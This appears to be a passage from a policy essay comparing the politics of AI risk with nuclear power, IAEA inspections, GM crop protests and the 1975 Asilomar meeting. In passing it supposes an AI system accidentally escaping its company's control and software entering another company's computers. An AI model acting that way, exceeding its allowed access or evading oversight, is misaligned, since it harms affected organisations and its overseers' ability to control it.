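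The argument has some force. Coal smoke has killed far more people than reactors have, and countries that gave up nuclear power often burned more fossil fuel instead. Public fear also raised costs by leading to hearings and new safety rules that slowed construction. But utilities were also cancelling reactors because they had overestimated demand, which would have hurt them even without protests. Public opinion also didn't decide the outcome everywhere. France, Germany and the United States had similar levels of support for nuclear power, but the French anti-nuclear movement had no political party behind it, and France kept building.

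The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weakest on licensing. A reactor needs a permit for a particular site, and opponents could stop a project just by delaying it until the developer could no longer afford the interest on its loans. A company can train a model without a public hearing where local residents can object. Data centres are AI's closest equivalent to reactors, which helps explain why opposition to AI has been most effective against them.

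Opponents of nuclear power also had advantages that AI's critics lack. Coal plants could supply the same electricity, so voters who blocked a reactor gave up nothing noticeable, and fossil fuel companies gained business. After Chernobyl, those companies gave more money to members of Congress, and the recipients became more likely to vote against nuclear bills. No equally rich industry would back a ban on new AI models, and more than a billion people use AI. Advocates of a pause therefore face a harder task than the anti-nuclear movement did, and warnings that fear will severely restrict AI look exaggerated.

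### Inspection as a model

Some people who want limits on AI admire a different part of nuclear history, the system of international inspections. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, soon welcomed the idea. The agency, established in 1957, sends inspectors to check that countries are not secretly turning civilian nuclear material into bombs.

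The model depends on nuclear power's military origins. Reactors and bombs use related materials, and Del Pero describes how fast breeder reactors, which produce plutonium as they run, made the overlap impossible to ignore in the 1970s. That overlap frightened the public, but it also made inspection possible. Uranium and plutonium are rare, detectable and hard to make, and the agency estimates that a bomb requires roughly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium or 8 of plutonium. Inspectors can weigh a country's stock and compare it with what the country declared.

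The closest AI equivalent to plutonium is the advanced chip. Few factories can make these chips, and large numbers of them draw a lot of power. But nobody knows how many chips a dangerous model would need, and the number falls as methods improve. Anyone who has a finished model can also copy it, which is impossible with plutonium.

Supporters of the comparison seldom mention that the IAEA is better equipped to catch deliberate violations than to prevent accidents. Its inspectors look for deliberate diversion of nuclear material to weapons, but its reactor safety standards are mostly advisory, and Chernobyl and Fukushima both happened while it existed. A similar agency for AI might catch a government breaking a treaty on superintelligence, but it would be much less useful against a company that followed the rules and accidentally lost control of its system, which is what many advocates fear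 most.

### One accident and public trust

Many people who work on AI safety expect the public to pay attention only after a "warning shot", a serious but not catastrophic accident. Stuart Russell has said in interviews that the head of an AI company told him governments would not regulate properly until there was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. Three Mile Island seems to support this view, since that one accident moved public opinion on new reactors from majority support to an even split.

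But accidents of similar severity have passed almost unnoticed. In 1969 an experimental reactor inside a Swiss mountain at Lucens partly melted down. The accident is rated five out of seven on the international scale of nuclear accidents, the same as Three Mile Island. Kristiansen (2017), in *Media and Risk*, writes that neither the press nor the public paid it much attention, and Switzerland opened its first commercial nuclear plant later that year.

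The Fukushima disaster, which began on March 11, 2011, had the opposite effect. The month before, 51.2 percent of voters in the canton of Bern had backed a new reactor. Three days after the disaster began, the Swiss energy minister suspended the licensing of all three planned plants, and by the end of May the government had decided to phase out nuclear power.

Germany and Belgium also changed course, but most countries with reactors did not, and opposition in France showed no lasting increase. In 2014, 63 percent of voters in Bern chose to let an old plant run for a few more years rather than shut it immediately. The size of an accident therefore predicts its political effect poorly. The effect seems to depend more on whether a movement is ready to interpret the accident and whether people already distrust those in charge.

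Kristiansen's review of research on news waves suggests that after a major event, journalists report similar incidents they would previously have ignored, and describe them in ways that make them seem more alike. Readers can then conclude that accidents have become more common when only the amount of coverage has increased.

AI's accidents have so far been more like the reactor accident at Lucens. Most people in the Engagious focus groups had not heard of the attack on Hugging Face. A reactor accident has a place and a date, and television can show cooling towers and families leaving home. When software enters another company's computers, there is little to film, and experts may disagree about whether it was an accident. The September alarm began with a resignation rather than an accident. A clearly visible AI accident might have a much larger effect, because distrust of the companies is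 already high and reporters now know the runaway frame well.

### Critics whom officials called hysterical

AI safety advocates can also answer people who call them hysterical by pointing out that officials said much the same about critics of nuclear power. Seaborg complained of anti-rationalism eight years before Three Mile Island. Kouts's one-in-a-billion estimate resembles the confidence of space shuttle managers before Challenger, an example Huw Price uses to argue against dismissing AI risk. The New Atlantis attacks modern defenders of nuclear power for likewise treating opponents as people who refuse to listen to science.

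An official who dismisses critics may still be right about the danger. Critics of nuclear power correctly predicted serious reactor accidents, but some of their fears were greatly exaggerated. In a New York Times poll after Three Mile Island, 36 percent of respondents thought such an accident could produce a mushroom cloud, which is impossible at a power reactor. Stories about reckless scientists are much older than nuclear power, and the IAEA (1991) recalls early warnings that "some fool in a laboratory" might blow up the universe. Familiar stories like Frankenstein can lead people to believe a false warning or dismiss a true one, so a warning's resemblance to them is not evidence of whether it is true.

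The greatest difference is who gives the warnings. The nuclear industry and its regulators promised safety, and most of the people who doubted them were outsiders. But in February 1976 three engineers resigned from General Electric's nuclear division to campaign against the reactors they had helped to design, and they later advised the makers of *The China Syndrome*. They were much more like Jacob Coxon than a typical protester was. However, no head of a reactor company agreed with them on television, whereas Dario Amodei partly agreed with Coxon there.

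An AI accident would damage trust differently from Three Mile Island. After Three Mile Island, people could say that the company had hidden the danger. AI companies have announced the danger repeatedly, so people would accuse them of knowing about it and carrying on, which may be harder to answer. Advocates with close ties to those companies would be in an awkward position, even though the accident would make their warnings look correct.

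### Genetically modified crops and Asilomar

Campaigners who want to stop or slow AI have also studied the European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops. American GM soya began to reach Europe in 1996, months after the British government admitted that people could probably catch a fatal brain disease from infected beef. Officials had insisted for years that the beef was safe, so the public had little trust in their assurances about GM food. In 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats. Other scientists severely criticised the experiment, but by early 1999 tabloids were campaigning against "Frankenstein food".

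Anti-GM protesters pressured shops as well as politicians. Sociology Lens' *If You Plant It, They Will Come* compares the movements in Britain and New Zealand and describes supermarkets as an important site in both countries, where activists told shoppers which products contained GM ingredients. British activists also destroyed trial crops, which were easy to find and identify.

The supermarkets gave in quickly because they could buy ordinary soya and shoppers saw no benefit from the modified kind. Politicians followed in June 1999, when several European governments said they would block new approvals. The European Union approved no new GM crops until 2004, and by then it had passed strict rules on labelling and tracing.

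The protesters against GM crops had narrower success than campaigners sometimes suggest. A reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a post about what AI protesters can learn from earlier movements, objected that Europe still imports many GM products and grows one variety of GM maize. That is true today, but Europe did freeze approvals for a time.

*Go Mobilize?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user charlieh943, draws lessons for people who want to pause AI. It recommends emphasising injustice, such as the public's lack of say, because reasoned arguments about risk do not mobilise people. It advises against sabotaging chip production but suggests that campaigners consider disrupting prominent AI events. Research on radical flanks gives reasons for caution about such disruption. The post also says that campaigns against individual companies are unlikely to stop AI, because developers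 care less about short-term profit than biotechnology firms did.

Supermarkets are an even stronger reason for doubt, because GM crops had to pass through a few shops that could easily refuse them, while AI reaches people directly through phones and office software, and many of them like it. Some advocates also find the comparison embarrassing because they think the protesters were wrong about the science. The reader of *Efficacy of AI Activism* wanted AI campaigners to be clearly different from the people who once protested against railways. Campaigners can copy a movement's tactics without agreeing with its cause, but opponents will point out the resemblance.

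In a comment, charlieh943 suggests that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by veterans of the American atomic bomb project, is a closer match for AI than the crop protests, because many AI researchers are themselves protesting. The geneticists' meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 may be closer still. The year before, leading biologists had asked colleagues worldwide to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. At the meeting, about 140 scientists agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US government based its 1976 guidelines on their plan.

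Asilomar shows that researchers can warn about their own work, pause it and be believed. It did not prevent public alarm, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments at local universities. But the scientists had advantages that AI researchers lack. There were few of them, most depended on public grants, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed, so they lost very little money by pausing. In 2017 a Future of Life Institute meeting at the same conference centre produced a set of principles for AI. By then Google, Facebook and several other companies were already competing to hire the people who attended.
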